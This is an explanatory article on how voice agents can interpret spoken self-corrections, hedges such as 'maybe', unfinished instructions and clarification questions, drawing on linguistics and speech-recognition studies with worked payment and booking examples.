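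Even without such a setting, it is hard to predict whether a recogniser will keep disfluencies. Wagner, Zusag and Thallinger (2026), in *Transcription Policy as a Latent Variable*, trained versions of OpenAI's Whisper recogniser on different mixtures of word-for-word and cleaned-up transcripts. When word-for-word transcripts made up between 15% and 85% of the mixture, the models sometimes wrote disfluencies down and sometimes left them out. Standard Whisper's alternative transcripts of the same disfluent recordings differed by about 15% of their characters, while its alternatives for clean speech barely differed. An agent that relies on Whisper might therefore receive one correction in full but lose a similar one on the next call.

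Speech recognisers can detect more disfluencies than they transcribe. Wagner and colleagues trained a few control tags that set Whisper's transcription style and left the rest of the model unchanged. Whisper's F-score for German disfluencies rose from 10% to 79%, though the training examples were all in English. A developer can therefore request a word-for-word transcript where the model supports it, and clean up a copy for display.

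Corrections can also be lost when speech is translated. In *The Role of Disfluencies in Speech Translation*, Züfle, Teleki and colleagues (2026) had people mark the errors that four systems made when translating English telephone speech. The systems left out a disfluency 1,098 times and mistranslated or invented one 446 times. Fillers had no measurable effect on translation quality, but false starts and self-repairs lowered it by 3 to 4 points. An agent working from translated speech could miss the disfluencies that change the user's request.

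Streaming transcribers create a different problem because they can finalise text, meaning they stop revising it, before the speaker corrects it. For example, a transcriber might accurately record and finalise "Send Maria two hundred" a moment before the speaker says "no, three hundred". An agent that treats the finalised words as the speaker's final intent will act on the first amount.

Giving the model the audio directly may not avoid these problems. Billa (2026), in *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis*, found that speech models build something like a transcript internally and depend on it, so they may lose some of the information that a written transcript leaves out.

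### A payment with two corrections

The sentence "Send Maria two hundred, no, three hundred dollars on Friday, sorry, to Marta" contains two corrections that need different treatment. In the table, a question mark means the latest word has put a value in doubt.

| Latest words | Recipient | Amount | Date | Withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Send Maria" | Maria | | | |
| "two hundred" | Maria | 200, unit unknown | | |
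| "no" | Maria? | 200? | | |
| "three hundred dollars" | Maria | $300 | | 200 |
| "on Friday" | Maria | $300 | Friday | 200 |
| "sorry" | Maria? | $300? | Friday? | 200 |
| "to Marta" | Marta | $300 | Friday | 200, Maria |

The first "no" probably concerns the amount, because the speaker has just said it. But the sentence could have continued "no, Marta" or "no, don't", so the agent has to keep every value open to correction until it hears more. "Three hundred" then matches "two hundred" in form, which shows that it replaces the amount. After "on Friday", the agent has a complete, grammatical order with the wrong recipient, and if the turn detector fires there, $300 goes to Maria.

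The usual clues fail on the second correction. "To Marta" starts with a preposition, and the most recent preposition is the "on" in "on Friday", so matching word classes would replace the date and produce "Send Maria three hundred dollars to Marta". STIR's search would not quite reach "Maria", which is eight words back even without counting "no" and "sorry".

A longer search would not solve the problem, because these methods treat the reparandum (the words being replaced) as an unbroken run that ends where the speaker breaks off. Cutting everything from "Maria" to "Friday" leaves "Send to Marta", with no amount or date.

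The agent can get the right answer by working with arguments instead of word positions. A payment has one argument that takes a person, so Marta replaces Maria regardless of where the name came in the sentence. "To Marta" doesn't conflict with the amount or the date, so both stay. Friday is less certain because the speaker may have been thinking of the day Maria gets paid, but nothing they said is a reason to drop it.

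Keeping the rest of the instruction unchanged is a weaker default when its details depend on each other. If a traveller says "Book the 9:15 to New York, no, Boston", there may be no 9:15 to Boston. The time identified a particular New York flight, so it's unclear whether the traveller wants to leave at about that time or just wants the next departure.

The payment also depends on the transcriber distinguishing "Marta" from "Maria". The names differ by one letter, and Mansoor and colleagues class a wrong word of four or more letters as a near miss if it differs from the right one by one or two letters. If the transcriber writes "sorry, to Maria", the correction looks like a repetition and the money goes to the wrong person.

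*AVERT* (Lee and Pfister, 2026) reports that recognition errors tend to concentrate in values such as names and that they persist from turn to turn. Its system checks each candidate value against the audio and against the values from other turns. With both checks, its score for getting every value right was 40.1%, compared with 38.3% when it corrected the text alone. Agreement between turns is good evidence against a mishearing, but when the user has changed a value on purpose, it counts against the new value. The audio check is therefore more useful for deliberate changes.

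### When the replacement fits two places

In "two tickets for June 1, no, 3", the "3" could replace "1" or "two", so the user wants either two tickets for June 3 or three tickets for June 1. Levelt's suggestion about matching words favours June 3, because "1" is the most recent number. That is a reasonable first guess but weak evidence for making a purchase, since someone counting friends while talking could easily mean three tickets.

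Transcription may have introduced the ambiguity. In a ticket request, "June first, no, third" corrects the date, while "June first, no, three" more likely corrects the number of tickets. Many transcribers convert number words to digits, and if one writes both "third" and "three" as "3", that distinction is lost. An agent with access to the original words should check them before asking the user.

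The scope of a correction can also be unclear when the replacement fits only one kind of argument. In "Book a flight to Boston and a hotel there for Friday, no, Saturday", the new day might apply to the hotel alone or to the whole trip. After "Cancel the nine o'clock and move the ten o'clock, no, don't", the user may want to stop one change or both. The calendar or an earlier remark may show which the user meant. Otherwise, the agent needs to ask before it does anything consequential.

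### "No" and "actually" without a correction

Words that introduce corrections also have other uses. "No onions" is part of an order, and "No, that's fine, book it" gives permission to go ahead. "Actually" introduces a corrected destination in "actually, make that Boston", but only adds emphasis in "the train that actually stops in Leeds".

A pause can reverse the meaning of an instruction. "Send Maria two hundred, no more" sets a limit, while "Send Maria two hundred, no, more" means she should get a larger payment. The words are the same, so the agent has to tell them apart by the timing or by a comma that the transcriber guessed.

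A rule that withdraws the previous value at every "no" would therefore introduce errors. It is safer to treat "no" as a sign that recent values may be wrong, and to wait for the next words before withdrawing any. "No, Boston" gives a new destination, so Boston replaces New York, while "no onions" is consistent with the existing order, so all earlier values stay. Language models should be able to draw this distinction from context, though in tests by Teleki and colleagues they handled corrections better than short expressions such as "I mean" and "you know".

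### Does the last value win?

A simple policy is to use the last value the user mentioned. It works for the New York and Boston example and for most of the corrections so far, but it is easy to break.

| What the user says | Last value mentioned | What the user wants |
|---|---|---|
| "To New York, no, Boston" | Boston | Boston |
| "To Boston, not New York" | New York | Boston |
| "Friday, no, Thursday, no, Friday" | Friday | Friday |
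| "Friday, no, Thursday, no, leave it as it was" | Thursday | Friday |
| "Friday, or is Thursday cheaper?" | Thursday | Friday for now, and an answer |
| "Two tickets for June 1, no, 3" | 3 | Unclear |

A user can mention a value without choosing it, as in "To Boston, not New York." A better policy is to use the last value the user asserted for each argument. This handles "not New York" correctly and keeps a question about Thursday from changing the booking. It can't settle the ticket example, where the argument itself is in doubt.

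To handle corrections that return to an earlier value, the agent needs an ordered history of each argument's values. If it permanently rules out a value once the user withdraws it, "Friday, no, Thursday, no, Friday" will leave it stuck on Thursday. If it deletes withdrawn values, it can't follow "leave it as it was" because it no longer has the original value. Even with the history, "scrap that" after a change from Friday to Thursday could mean going back to Friday or dropping the whole request.

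Nobody seems to have counted how often these exceptions occur in requests to voice agents. Plain replacements are probably much more common, so "last value wins" would score well on a test made up mainly of them. The policy still seems too unreliable for payments and bookings, because an exception produces a valid but wrong order that later checks won't catch.

### Why the withdrawn words should stay on record

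Later words can depend on the reparandum for their meaning, as in "Peter was, well, he was fired". In "Send it to Maria, no, to her sister", the agent can interpret "her" only if it has kept "Maria". It also needs the old value to work out the new one in "Friday, no, the day after" and "two hundred, no, fifty more than that".

In *Incremental Interpretation*, Milward and Cooper give an invented example in which a speaker mentions "the old man and his wife", starts again, and then says just "the man". The listener still knows that the man is old, although that detail is only in the abandoned words.

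Listeners seem to hold on to the replaced words. Lau and Ferreira tested this in *Lingering effects of disfluent material on comprehension of garden path sentences* (2005) with sentences like "The girl selected for the role celebrated", which are hard to follow because people first take "selected" to be the main verb. Listeners accepted the sentence more readily when the speaker first said "chosen" and corrected it to "selected" than when the speaker first said "picked". "Chosen" can't be the main verb there, whereas "picked" can, so the grammar of the withdrawn word still affected how listeners interpreted the sentence.

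The experiment concerns grammar in constructed sentences, so it doesn't show that people remember a withdrawn name or price. It does suggest that human listeners don't simply delete the reparandum, and speakers can rely on that when they say "her sister".

Eshghi and Ashrafzadeh (2023), in *Learning to generate and corr- uh I mean repair language in real-time*, describe a way to program this. Their system produces speech, using the same machinery it would use to interpret it. It stores the sentence as a path with a partial meaning after each word. When the intended message changes, the program steps back along the path until it reaches a partial meaning that fits the new message, and continues from there. It keeps the words it stepped back over and marks them as repaired, so that later words can refer to them. In an automatic evaluation, the system produced correct self-repairs 85% of the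 time.

An agent can do something similar with each argument. After the payment sentence, it would store Marta as the recipient and $300 as the amount, and mark the earlier values, Maria and $200, as withdrawn. Only the current values should go into the tool call. If the bank then finds no account for Marta, the agent should not fall back on Maria, even though hers is the only other name on record.

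## Deciding what a hedge means for the action

After resolving any corrections, an agent may know which action the user described but not whether to take it. In "Maybe cancel the dentist", the action and the appointment are clear, but "maybe" could mean that the user hasn't decided, or it could just soften the request.

### What a hedge can weaken

The right response depends on which part of the request the hedge weakens.

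| What the hedge weakens | Example | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|
| A value | "A table around six" | Accept a range and choose within it |
| The speaker's knowledge | "I think it's Gate 12" | Check the fact |
| The decision | "Maybe cancel it" | Hold the action until the user decides |
| The imposition on the listener | "Could you maybe cancel it?" | Proceed as asked |

Hedges on values were the starting point for Lakoff (1973), in *Hedges*, who was interested in words that "make things fuzzier or less fuzzy". His list therefore includes "very" as well as "roughly" and "sort of". He used fuzzy set theory, in which something can belong to a category to any degree between 0 and 1. An option that has to meet two requirements meets them both only as well as it meets the weaker one:

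degree(A and B) = min(degree(A), degree(B))

Suppose a user asks for "a table around six, somewhere fairly cheap", and the agent scores three restaurants. The degrees here are invented.

| Option | "Around six" | "Fairly cheap" | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6:00, $70 a head | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 6:20, $35 a head | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| 7:30, $30 a head | 0.0 | 0.9 | 0.0 |

The 6:20 table is the best fit. An agent that turned "around six" into 6:00 before searching would have found only the expensive table. Some hedges also exclude the top of a scale. Lakoff points out that "sort of tall" describes people of medium height but not very tall ones, so a request for something "sort of spicy" rules out the hottest dish on the menu.

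Prince, Frader and Bosk (1982), in *On hedging in physician-physician discourse*, studied doctors in a paediatric intensive-care unit and distinguished two kinds of hedge. An approximator makes the value itself less exact, as in "His feet were sort of blue". "I think his feet were blue" contains a shield, which leaves the colour unchanged but weakens the speaker's commitment to the claim. Gribanova and Gaidukova, in *Hedging in different types of discourse*, use a finer version of this scheme that includes attribution shields, which assign a claim to someone else. For example, "Maria says it's Gate 12" gives the agent a source to check as well as the gate number.

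The linguist John Skelton objected that this division works better for sentences in the abstract than for language in use, according to *Hedging*, an overview of the linguistic research. For example, "Pay the electricity bill, it's about two hundred" contains an approximator, but the bill has an exact amount that the user doesn't remember, so the agent should look it up rather than pick a number near 200. "Send Maria about two hundred" has no bill to check, and the agent can't transfer a range, so the user has to choose the amount.

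Approximators and shields both apply to statements, which can be true or false. An instruction can't be true or false, so "maybe cancel it" doesn't fit either type well. Here the hedge weakens the decision to cancel, so the agent should leave the appointment in place. It can still do things that are easy to undo, such as looking up the cancellation fee.

The fourth use is politeness. In Brown and Levinson's theory, best known from its 1987 version, a request threatens the listener's "face", or public self-image, and speakers soften it to limit the damage. *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy* (2026) summarises the theory's four strategies as speaking directly, affirming the listener, minimising the imposition and hinting. The choice depends on the relative power of speaker and listener, how well they know each other and how much the speaker is asking for. Hedges mainly serve to minimise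 the imposition, a strategy Brown and Levinson call negative politeness.

"Could you maybe cancel it?" is literally a question about what the agent can do, but it is also a request to cancel a booking. People generally respond to both the question and the request. In an example from Clark (1979), when asked whether someone is in, a person replies "Yes, she is" and adds "I'll get her". An agent that answers "Yes, I can" but doesn't cancel the booking has missed the request.

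Both doubt and politeness lead people to hedge more when more is at stake. Bigger requests call for more softening, and *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) cites evidence that people hedge more when discussing serious consequences, such as poor financial decisions. An agent will therefore hear many hedges about large payments, where it most needs to know whether the user is unsure or just being polite.

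### Small changes that reverse the answer

An agent can't use a list of hedge words to decide what to do, because a small change in wording or tone can change which action is right.

| What the user says | Response | With a small change | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Cancel it at maybe six" | Cancel at about six | "Maybe cancel it at six" | Hold |
| "Could you cancel it?" | Cancel | "Could I cancel it?" | Explain the cancellation terms |
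| "I think it's Friday" | Check the date | "I think Friday" | Treat Friday as a tentative choice |
| "Cancel it" with a falling pitch | Cancel | "Cancel it?" with a rising pitch | Hold and find out what the user is asking |
| "Sign me up, sounds great", said sincerely | Start the sign-up | The same words, said sarcastically | Record a refusal |

Jeong (2018), in *Intonation and Sentence Type Conventions*, found experimental evidence that English has two kinds of statement spoken with a rising pitch, one that asserts something and one that asks. A user who says "My flight's at six?" could be giving the agent the time or asking it to confirm the time. The two kinds differ in form as well as function, so an agent that hears the audio may be able to tell them apart, but it probably can't do so from a transcript that ends in a question mark.

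Reluctance is also easy to confuse with indecision. Someone who sighs and says "I guess cancel it" about a meeting may have made up their mind but dislike the outcome. The preceding conversation is often a better guide than the hedge or the tone. The speaker is probably giving an order if they have just heard that the meeting clashes with a funeral, but is more likely to be still choosing if they have just asked what the options are.

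### What "um" and a rising voice tell a listener

Speakers can also reveal doubt through pauses, fillers and intonation. Much of the experimental evidence comes from people answering questions. In 1993, Smith and Clark asked 25 students 40 general-knowledge questions each, all with one-word answers. *Using uh and um in spontaneous speaking* (Clark and Fox Tree, 2002) reports that students took an average of 8.83 seconds to give their final answer when they began with "um", 2.65 seconds when they began with "uh" and 2.23 seconds when they used no filler. Before they had found the answer, the students seemed to know how long the search would take.

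Brennan and Williams (1995), in *The Feeling of Anothers Knowing*, tested whether listeners notice such signs:

1. They repeated Smith and Clark's study, asked respondents how well they felt they knew each answer, and tested whether they could recognise the right one.
2. Listeners heard the recorded replies and rated how likely the speakers were to know the answers. They gave lower ratings to answers that came late or with rising intonation.
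3. The researchers edited recordings so that the reply came after one second or five. The longer delay lowered the ratings for answers, and a filler lowered them more than silence did.

Delay had the opposite effect for replies such as "I don't know". The longer people took to give such a reply, the more inclined listeners were to think they knew the answer. Delay seems to weaken whatever reply follows it. If the same is true of permission, a slow "yes" or "no" to "Shall I cancel it?" is weaker than a quick one.

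That is a big assumption, because these experiments measured whether people knew a fact, not whether they wanted something done. An agent needs an estimate of how often people who say "um, yes" later withdraw the request, and nobody seems to have measured that.

Clark and Fox Tree argue that speakers use "uh" and "um" to announce a delay, not to express doubt. They studied 170,000 words of British conversation, mostly between academics who didn't know they were being recorded. A further delay followed 61% of "um"s but only 29% of "uh"s. They think listeners work out the reason for the delay from context. One speaker said "um" while trying to remember the title of a novel. Another, offered vermouth, whisky or wine, said "uh, oh dear" because she couldn't decide.

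Other researchers have challenged parts of this account. Levelt regarded "uh" as a symptom of trouble, not a word that speakers choose. Brennan and Williams had already found no support for a difference in meaning between "um" and "uh". In 2005, Kraljic and Brennan proposed three tests for whether speakers design a feature of speech for their listeners: speakers produce it regularly, listeners can interpret it, and it varies with what the speaker intends to communicate. Hesitations do well on the first two tests, but the evidence on the third is weaker.

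A filler can have several causes, which matters more to an agent than whether it is a signal or a symptom. Barr's *Trouble in Mind* gives three: failing to recall a word, lacking confidence in a claim, and needing time to plan something complicated. The filler's position gives some indication of the cause. "Send it to, um, Marta" suggests that the user is searching for a name. "Um, yes, send it", in reply to a request for permission, is more likely to show doubt about sending.

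Acoustic signs of doubt also include slower speech, more pauses and a quieter or less steady voice, according to work cited in *Audio-Text Cross-Attention with Psycholinguistic Support Features for Ambivalence/Hesitancy Recognition* (2026). All of these can have other causes, and an agent that treats pauses as doubt would more often question people who stutter.

In a cascaded system, the language model may receive none of these signs. *Affective Marker Fusion with ASR-Erased Time for Behavioural Ambivalence and Hesitancy Recognition* (2026) reports that only 7% of the Whisper transcripts in one collection of ambivalent and hesitant speech contained any filler. The transcripts do have timestamps, and a deleted "um" leaves a gap between them. The study's system uses sixteen timing measures, including the length of the gap just before a contrast word such as "but". A voice agent could pass similar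 timing information to its language model along with the words.

### How models read hedged speech

Language models interpret isolated words of doubt much as people do. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 models to convert eleven expressions, from "impossible" to "certain", into numbers from 0 to 100. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people did. The largest difference was for "possible", which averaged about 51 for the models and 37 for people. People were split on this word, with some putting it close to zero and others close to 50. If the models' tendency carries over to requests, an agent told "it's possible I'll need the room" may assume the chance is about even when the user means it is remote.

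The claim attached to a hedge also affects how a model reads it. Petridis and colleagues cite earlier work by Belem and colleagues, who found that models assign a higher probability to the same expression of uncertainty when they already believe the statement it qualifies. People do this too, but much less. If a user says "I think it's Gate 12" and the agent has an out-of-date record that also shows Gate 12, the match might make the agent more confident and less likely to check.

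Working out why someone hedged seems to be harder. In *T-FIX* (2025), experts who reviewed a model's judgements of politeness agreed with it about "please" and "thank you" but found that it often overrated "I think", "maybe" and "could you" as signs of politeness. An agent with the same bias would treat "maybe cancel it" as a polite order. *Evaluating Large language models on Understanding Korean indirect Speech acts* (2025) found that most models did significantly worse on indirect speech acts than on direct ones, while people did about equally well on both. Claude 3 Opus was the exception and did slightly better on the indirect ones. All of those models are now old, so the gap may have narrowed.

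Access to the audio should help in principle. In *What Do Prosody and Text Convey?* (2025), Yadavalli, Pimentel and colleagues estimated that the audio of television and podcast speech carries more than ten times as much information about sarcasm and emotion as the text does, but adds comparatively little about whether an utterance is a question. Models, however, benefit only modestly from audio. In *When Models Hear What They Expect* (2026), adding audio to the text raised average sarcasm-detection scores by 1.0 to 6.8 percentage points. The models missed less sarcasm but produced more false alarms, and they detected almost no sarcasm from intonation alone.

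*Almost Human, Except When It Matters* (Mangla, 2026) comes closest to testing what agents do with such cues. Each of its 183 scenarios keeps the caller's words the same while changing the voice or background sound, and in nearly all of them the correct tool call changes too. In one, the caller says "Oh yeah, sign me up for that, sounds amazing", and the agent should start an enrolment if the caller is sincere but record a refusal if the caller is sarcastic. Across 28 systems, the agents carried out the routine request on 41% of the calls where the sound required a protective action, but took unnecessary precautions on only 12% of the ordinary calls.

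Some of that imbalance comes from the design, because the words always pointed to the routine action. Failure to hear the cue explains only part of the rest. Even when the four leading systems recognised a caller's state, they followed the words in 52% of cases involving quiet states such as confusion, resignation or sarcasm, compared with 6% for acute alarm such as panic. An undecided user is likely to sound more like the callers in quiet states.

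An agent can also lose track of a user's doubt between turns. Gosai and colleagues found that models scored 36.5% lower on remembering a sound or tone of voice from an earlier turn than on remembering what someone had said. If a user sounds unsure about a date early in a long booking, the agent may no longer take that into account when it pays.

None of these studies tests hedged instructions to agents that act. Mangla's scenarios vary the sound but not the wording, so they don't compare "cancel it" with "maybe cancel it". *No Universal Courtesy* (2026) studies how politeness affects language models in several languages, with prompts such as "If it's not too much trouble, could you explain how machine translation works?" These ask for information, so a misread hedge does little harm. The agent benchmarks that *Agents' Last Doubt* (2026) reviews cover ambiguous goals, missing details and unavailable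 tools, but a hedged instruction can specify every argument completely and unambiguously. The recommendations in this section's first table are therefore based on linguistics and the harm each mistake would do, not on measured results from agents.

### Politeness taken for doubt, and doubt taken for an order

An agent that treats every hedge as doubt will keep asking polite users whether they mean what they say. Someone who makes twenty requests a day and softens six of them would get six needless questions. After a week, they may start saying "yes" without listening, and the question would then do little to protect them when they really were undecided.

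Treating doubt as an order causes less frequent but more serious harm. A user who says "maybe cancel the flight" while thinking aloud could lose a fare that is no longer sold. Current agents probably tend towards this mistake. Mangla's results suggest this, and *Great Listeners, Poor Decision-Makers* (Latif, Sandu and colleagues, 2026) cites a test in which text agents were 21 percentage points better at acting when they should than at holding back when they should.

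As with endpoints, an agent needs more certainty when a mistake would do more harm. It can treat "maybe play some jazz" as an order, because the user can stop the music, but it shouldn't treat "maybe delete the folder" as one.

Telling the agent how to handle doubt appears to help. On Mangla's emotional calls, the four leading systems did detectably better than a words-only pipeline only when the scenario stated the relevant rule. For calls without a stated rule, adding the rule and a description of the caller's voice raised Gemini 3.7 Flash's score from 0.40 to 0.83 out of 1. The descriptions came from the test's own specifications, so a live system would have less accurate ones. A developer could still easily add a rule such as "If the user hedges the decision to pay, cancel or delete, hold the action."

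How much a hedge reveals also depends on how often that person hedges when sure. Suppose that 10% of two users' requests are undecided, and that both say "maybe" in 80% of those. The first also says "maybe" in 40% of firm requests, out of politeness, and the second in only 2%. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a "maybe" means indecision is:

- First user: (0.10 × 0.80) ÷ (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.40) = 18%
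- Second user: (0.10 × 0.80) ÷ (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.02) = 82%

These rates are invented, but they show why one fixed meaning for "maybe" would serve both users badly. For the first user, an agent could reasonably make a change that is easy to reverse, but an 18% chance of indecision is too high for cancelling a non-refundable ticket.

A user's own habits are a better guide to what a hedge means than group averages. *Hedging* describes a long disagreement about gender and hedging. Robin Lakoff argued in 1975 that hedges were typical of women's speech, while O'Barr and Atkins linked them in 1980 to low social power. Holmes found in 1990 that women often used them to show solidarity rather than uncertainty. In a 1993 comparison of student essays, Finns hedged more than Americans, and Finnish men hedged more than Finnish women. An agent that guessed what a hedge meant from a caller's voice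 or accent would often be wrong, and it would question some groups more than others without good reason.

Intonation may also be more useful in some languages than in others. One model in *When Models Hear What They Expect* gained 5.3 percentage points from audio in Chinese but only 2.7 in English. If developers tune a rule for detecting doubt on English calls, it may need new thresholds for other languages.

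A speaker may leave a request unfinished to be polite. *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production* (2025) lists deliberate incompleteness as a strategy, with the example "Well, if you could just..." Someone in the same room might see what the speaker wants and do it. A voice agent may recognise the politeness but be unable to identify the requested action.

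## Completing a half-finished instruction, asking or confirming

When a user says "Well, if you could just..." and stops, the agent can wait, guess the rest or ask for it. Human listeners do all three, and their choice depends largely on how much context they already share with the speaker.

### How people finish each other's sentences

Howes, Purver and colleagues (2011), in *On Incrementality in Dialogue*, counted how often a contribution to a conversation continues or completes an earlier one. Almost 20% of contributions did, and nearly 3% continued or completed someone else's words. In one example, a woman says "I got them from that er", and another speaker adds the shop's name, "Top Marks".

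A completion can fit grammatically and still not be what the speaker had in mind. In another of their examples, a daughter begins "Oh here dad, a good way to get those corners out", her father adds "is to stick yer finger inside", and she replies, "Well, that's one way." His guess does no harm because she can still give her own method. If an agent completes a user's text message this way and sends it, the user can't correct it first.

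In *Finishing each other's . . . Responding to incomplete contributions in dialogue*, Howes, Healey and colleagues (2012) tested what leads people to offer a completion. Sixteen pairs of students debated an ethical dilemma by text chat. Occasionally the software cut a message off partway, added dots and held back the rest for 12 seconds. Recipients responded to 171 of the 241 cut-off messages (71%) in that time. They continued the sentence in 42% of these responses and asked for clarification in 24%. Sometimes they did both, as when one partner answered "the guy who knows how to..." with "fly?"

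Shared context made the biggest difference. 49% of responses continued the message when its topic was already under discussion, compared with 26% when the topic was new. Being able to predict what kind of word came next was not enough by itself. This is a reason for caution with language models, which can nearly always produce a plausible next word. "Late" often follows "I'll be", but that is little evidence of what this user wants to tell Sam.

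Some of the cut-off messages happened to look complete, and recipients treated those differently.

| | Looked unfinished | Looked complete |
|---|---|---|
| Messages cut off | 201 | 40 |
| Drew a response | 69% | 83% |
| Responses asking for clarification | 28% | 6% |

People almost never asked about a message that could stand alone, even when it was followed by dots. "Book me a flight to New York" can also stand alone, so an agent that hears it before a pause may not notice that something is missing.

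In a collection of recorded speech that Howes and colleagues had studied earlier, nobody ever continued 36% of the incomplete contributions. They suggest that the endings were too predictable to need saying. But some of the speakers may have given up on what they were saying. If a user does the same partway through an instruction, an agent that supplies the ending would carry out a request the user had dropped.

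### Guessing the rest or asking for it

Addlesee and Eshghi (2024), in *You have interrupted me again!*, compared guessing the rest of an unfinished question with asking the user for it. They wanted to help people with dementia, who often pause to search for a word and find that the assistant interrupts them. Their main test used 21,000 questions cut off just before a final name or similar detail, as in "Who was the father of", because mid-sentence pauses often come before names.

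The version that asks works in four steps:

1. A program turns the fragment into a database query, with a placeholder where the missing piece belongs.
2. The assistant asks for that piece, for example with "The father of who?"
3. The program interprets the reply and puts it in the placeholder.
4. It runs the completed query.

This version answered only 0.77% fewer questions correctly than a system that received the whole question. The alternative, which used a language model to predict the missing words, did much worse. Its completions were sensible but arbitrary, since almost any book could follow "Who wrote".

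A second test covered sentences in general and measured how much of the original meaning each method recovered. The best method that asked the user for the missing words lost 1.6 points, while guessing them lost more than 6. Another method got the missing words from the user but attached them to the sentence without working out where they belonged, and it also lost more than 6 points. So asking helps only if the agent knows which gap the answer fills.

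These results are a best case for asking, because the "user" always replied with exactly the words the researchers had removed. A real user may have forgotten the name, changed the subject or not heard the question. Addlesee and Eshghi say a study with real users is still needed to establish whether the method improves accessibility.

They also collected 3,000 clarification questions from people, which averaged just over four words, and tested whether language models could produce similar ones. Given only the fragment, the models never produced the short follow-ups that people often use. Some of the larger ones wrote long passages about the topic instead of asking anything. After seeing examples with explanations, GPT-4 nearly always asked a short question, usually ending in a word such as "who" or "where". The models date from 2023, and current ones may need less guidance.

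### Whether every value has a source

For an agent that acts, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Duopra*, give an explicit test of whether it has enough information. Duopra is a full-duplex model that they trained to make tool calls. Under their test, a call is justified only if each required argument has one of these sources:

- the user's speech, with the last correction taken as final
- the result of an earlier call
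- the context of the session, including any defaults it specifies

If the agent has no source for a required value, it should ask for only that value and act once it has the answer. It should use the defaults for any missing optional arguments.

| Instruction | Argument | Source | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Text Sam that I'll be..." | Recipient | The user's words, if there is only one Sam | Keep it |
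| | Message | None | Ask |
| "Move the meeting to, um, you know" | Meeting | The calendar, if only one meeting fits | Keep it |
| | New time | None, unless the user mentioned one earlier | Ask, or offer the earlier time |

The text message is easy to get wrong because software that checks only whether the message argument is filled would accept "I'll be" and send Sam half a sentence. "I'll be late" is a complete sentence, but the user never said "late". The calendar might show that the user's meeting has overrun, which makes "late" more likely, but it doesn't show that the user wants to tell Sam so.

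In the other request, "you know" could be filler or mean that the agent already has the answer. The agent should look back through the conversation before asking. If the user said earlier that Thursday at three would suit everyone, the agent can offer that time. If not, it has to ask, but even "Move it to when?" assumes that the user was going to name a time, and they may have been about to name a room.

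The test also rules out some needless questions. "Add the cheapest one to my cart" requires a product number that the user can't be expected to know, but an earlier search can supply it. But the agent must know which arguments are required to apply the test. In some designs, the model that talks to the user can't see the tools' requirements and passes each request to a second model. Chen and colleagues point out that this can lead to extra clarification and delay.

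Defaults need care because they can make an unfinished instruction look complete. If a booking tool assumes one passenger and the user pauses before adding "and my daughter", the tool will treat the request as complete and book one ticket.

Even when every value has a source, the user may not have finished speaking or made a decision. "Move the dentist to Monday" passes the test during the pause before "no, Tuesday", and "maybe cancel the dentist" passes even if the user is still thinking about it. Chen and colleagues apply the test once the request has ended, so it depends on identifying the endpoint correctly. *DuplexLedger* (2026), a benchmark of what full-duplex agents remember, covers cases where the endpoint is uncertain. When a user pauses partway through an utterance, a correct system waits for the rest and doesn't commit a provisional value just because the silence is long.

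### When a question is worth its cost

Even when every value has a source, the agent may have misheard one or attached it to the wrong argument. It then has to decide whether the remaining doubt justifies a question. The calculation is like the earlier one for waiting, but *p* is now the probability that the agent's interpretation is right, *L* the loss if it acts on a wrong one, and *q* the cost of asking, including the user's time and annoyance. Acting at once has an expected loss of (1 − *p*) × *L*. Asking costs *q*, if the answer settles the matter. The agent should therefore ask when:

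(1 − *p*) × *L* > *q*

With *p* = 0.95 and *q* = 0.2, the answer depends on what is at stake.

| | *L* = 2 | *L* = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Example of a mistake | Playing the wrong album | Buying the wrong non-refundable ticket |
| Expected loss from acting | 0.1 | 5 |
| Cost of asking | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Better choice | Act | Ask |
| Confidence needed to act without asking | 90% | 99.8% |

The last row comes from solving the formula for *p*, which gives 1 − *q*/*L*. Confidence in a purchase instruction can easily fall to 95%. If the instruction has five values and each is independently 99% likely to be right, the chance that all five are right is about 95%. The agent can usually keep *q* low by asking only about the least certain value.

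The formula assumes that every question gets a correct answer. If a question exposes and corrects a mistake only a fraction *s* of the time, and the agent otherwise goes ahead with its original interpretation, it should ask when *s* × (1 − *p*) × *L* is greater than *q*. With *L* = 5 and *q* = 0.2, a question that always works reduces the expected loss by 0.25, so it is just worth asking. If *s* is 0.6, the reduction is only 0.15 and the agent should act without asking. For the expensive ticket, the same question reduces the expected loss by 3, so it is still well worth asking, but the remaining expected loss of 2 may be a reason to check in some other way as well.

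The agent also has to estimate *p*, and it may be overconfident. If it puts *p* at 0.95 but is right only 80% of the time, the expected loss from the low-stakes action is 0.4 rather than 0.1, and it should have asked. The value of *q* varies too, because the sixth question in a day annoys people more than the first, and answering takes more effort for someone who stutters. The formula also leaves out the option of doing nothing, which is usually safe when the request is to delete something but not when someone needs an alarm to wake up at six.

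An advantage of asking is that it gives the turn back to the user, who may use it to make a correction the agent had no reason to expect.

### Asking so that the user can answer briefly

Dingemanse, Roberts and colleagues (2015), in *Universal Principles in the Repair of Communication Problems*, studied how listeners ask about something they haven't heard or understood. They recorded informal conversation in 12 languages, including Argentine Sign Language, from eight language families. In 48.5 hours they found 2,053 such requests, or about one every 1.4 minutes, and most were of three types.

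| Type | Example from conversation | Version for "Text Sam that I'll be..." |
|---|---|---|
| Open request | "Huh?" | "Sorry?" |
| Specific request | "Who?" | "You'll be what?" |
| Offer to confirm | "She had a boy?" | "You'll be late?" |

In all 12 languages, people tended to ask the most specific question they could. The more specific the question, the shorter the reply was relative to the original turn. People used open requests more when there was noise, when two people had spoken at once or when the listener was busy with something else. If one question failed to clear up the problem, the next was more likely to be specific.

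A transcript in *Repair* shows that a specific question can take little effort to answer. Nina is talking about the hedge in her garden, and Clarence asks about the one part he missed by repeating some of her words with a question word. She answers only "The hedge". If he had just said "Huh?", she would probably have had to repeat more of her sentence.

An agent should likewise say "You'll be what?" rather than "I didn't understand your request." It already has Sam's name, and the second reply invites the user to start again, which gives the transcriber another chance to mishear the name.

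Before a high-stakes action, asking for the missing detail may be safer than offering a guess to confirm. A user who is only half listening can still say "yes" to "Thursday at three?" Answering "What time on Thursday?" takes slightly longer, but the reply has to contain the time.

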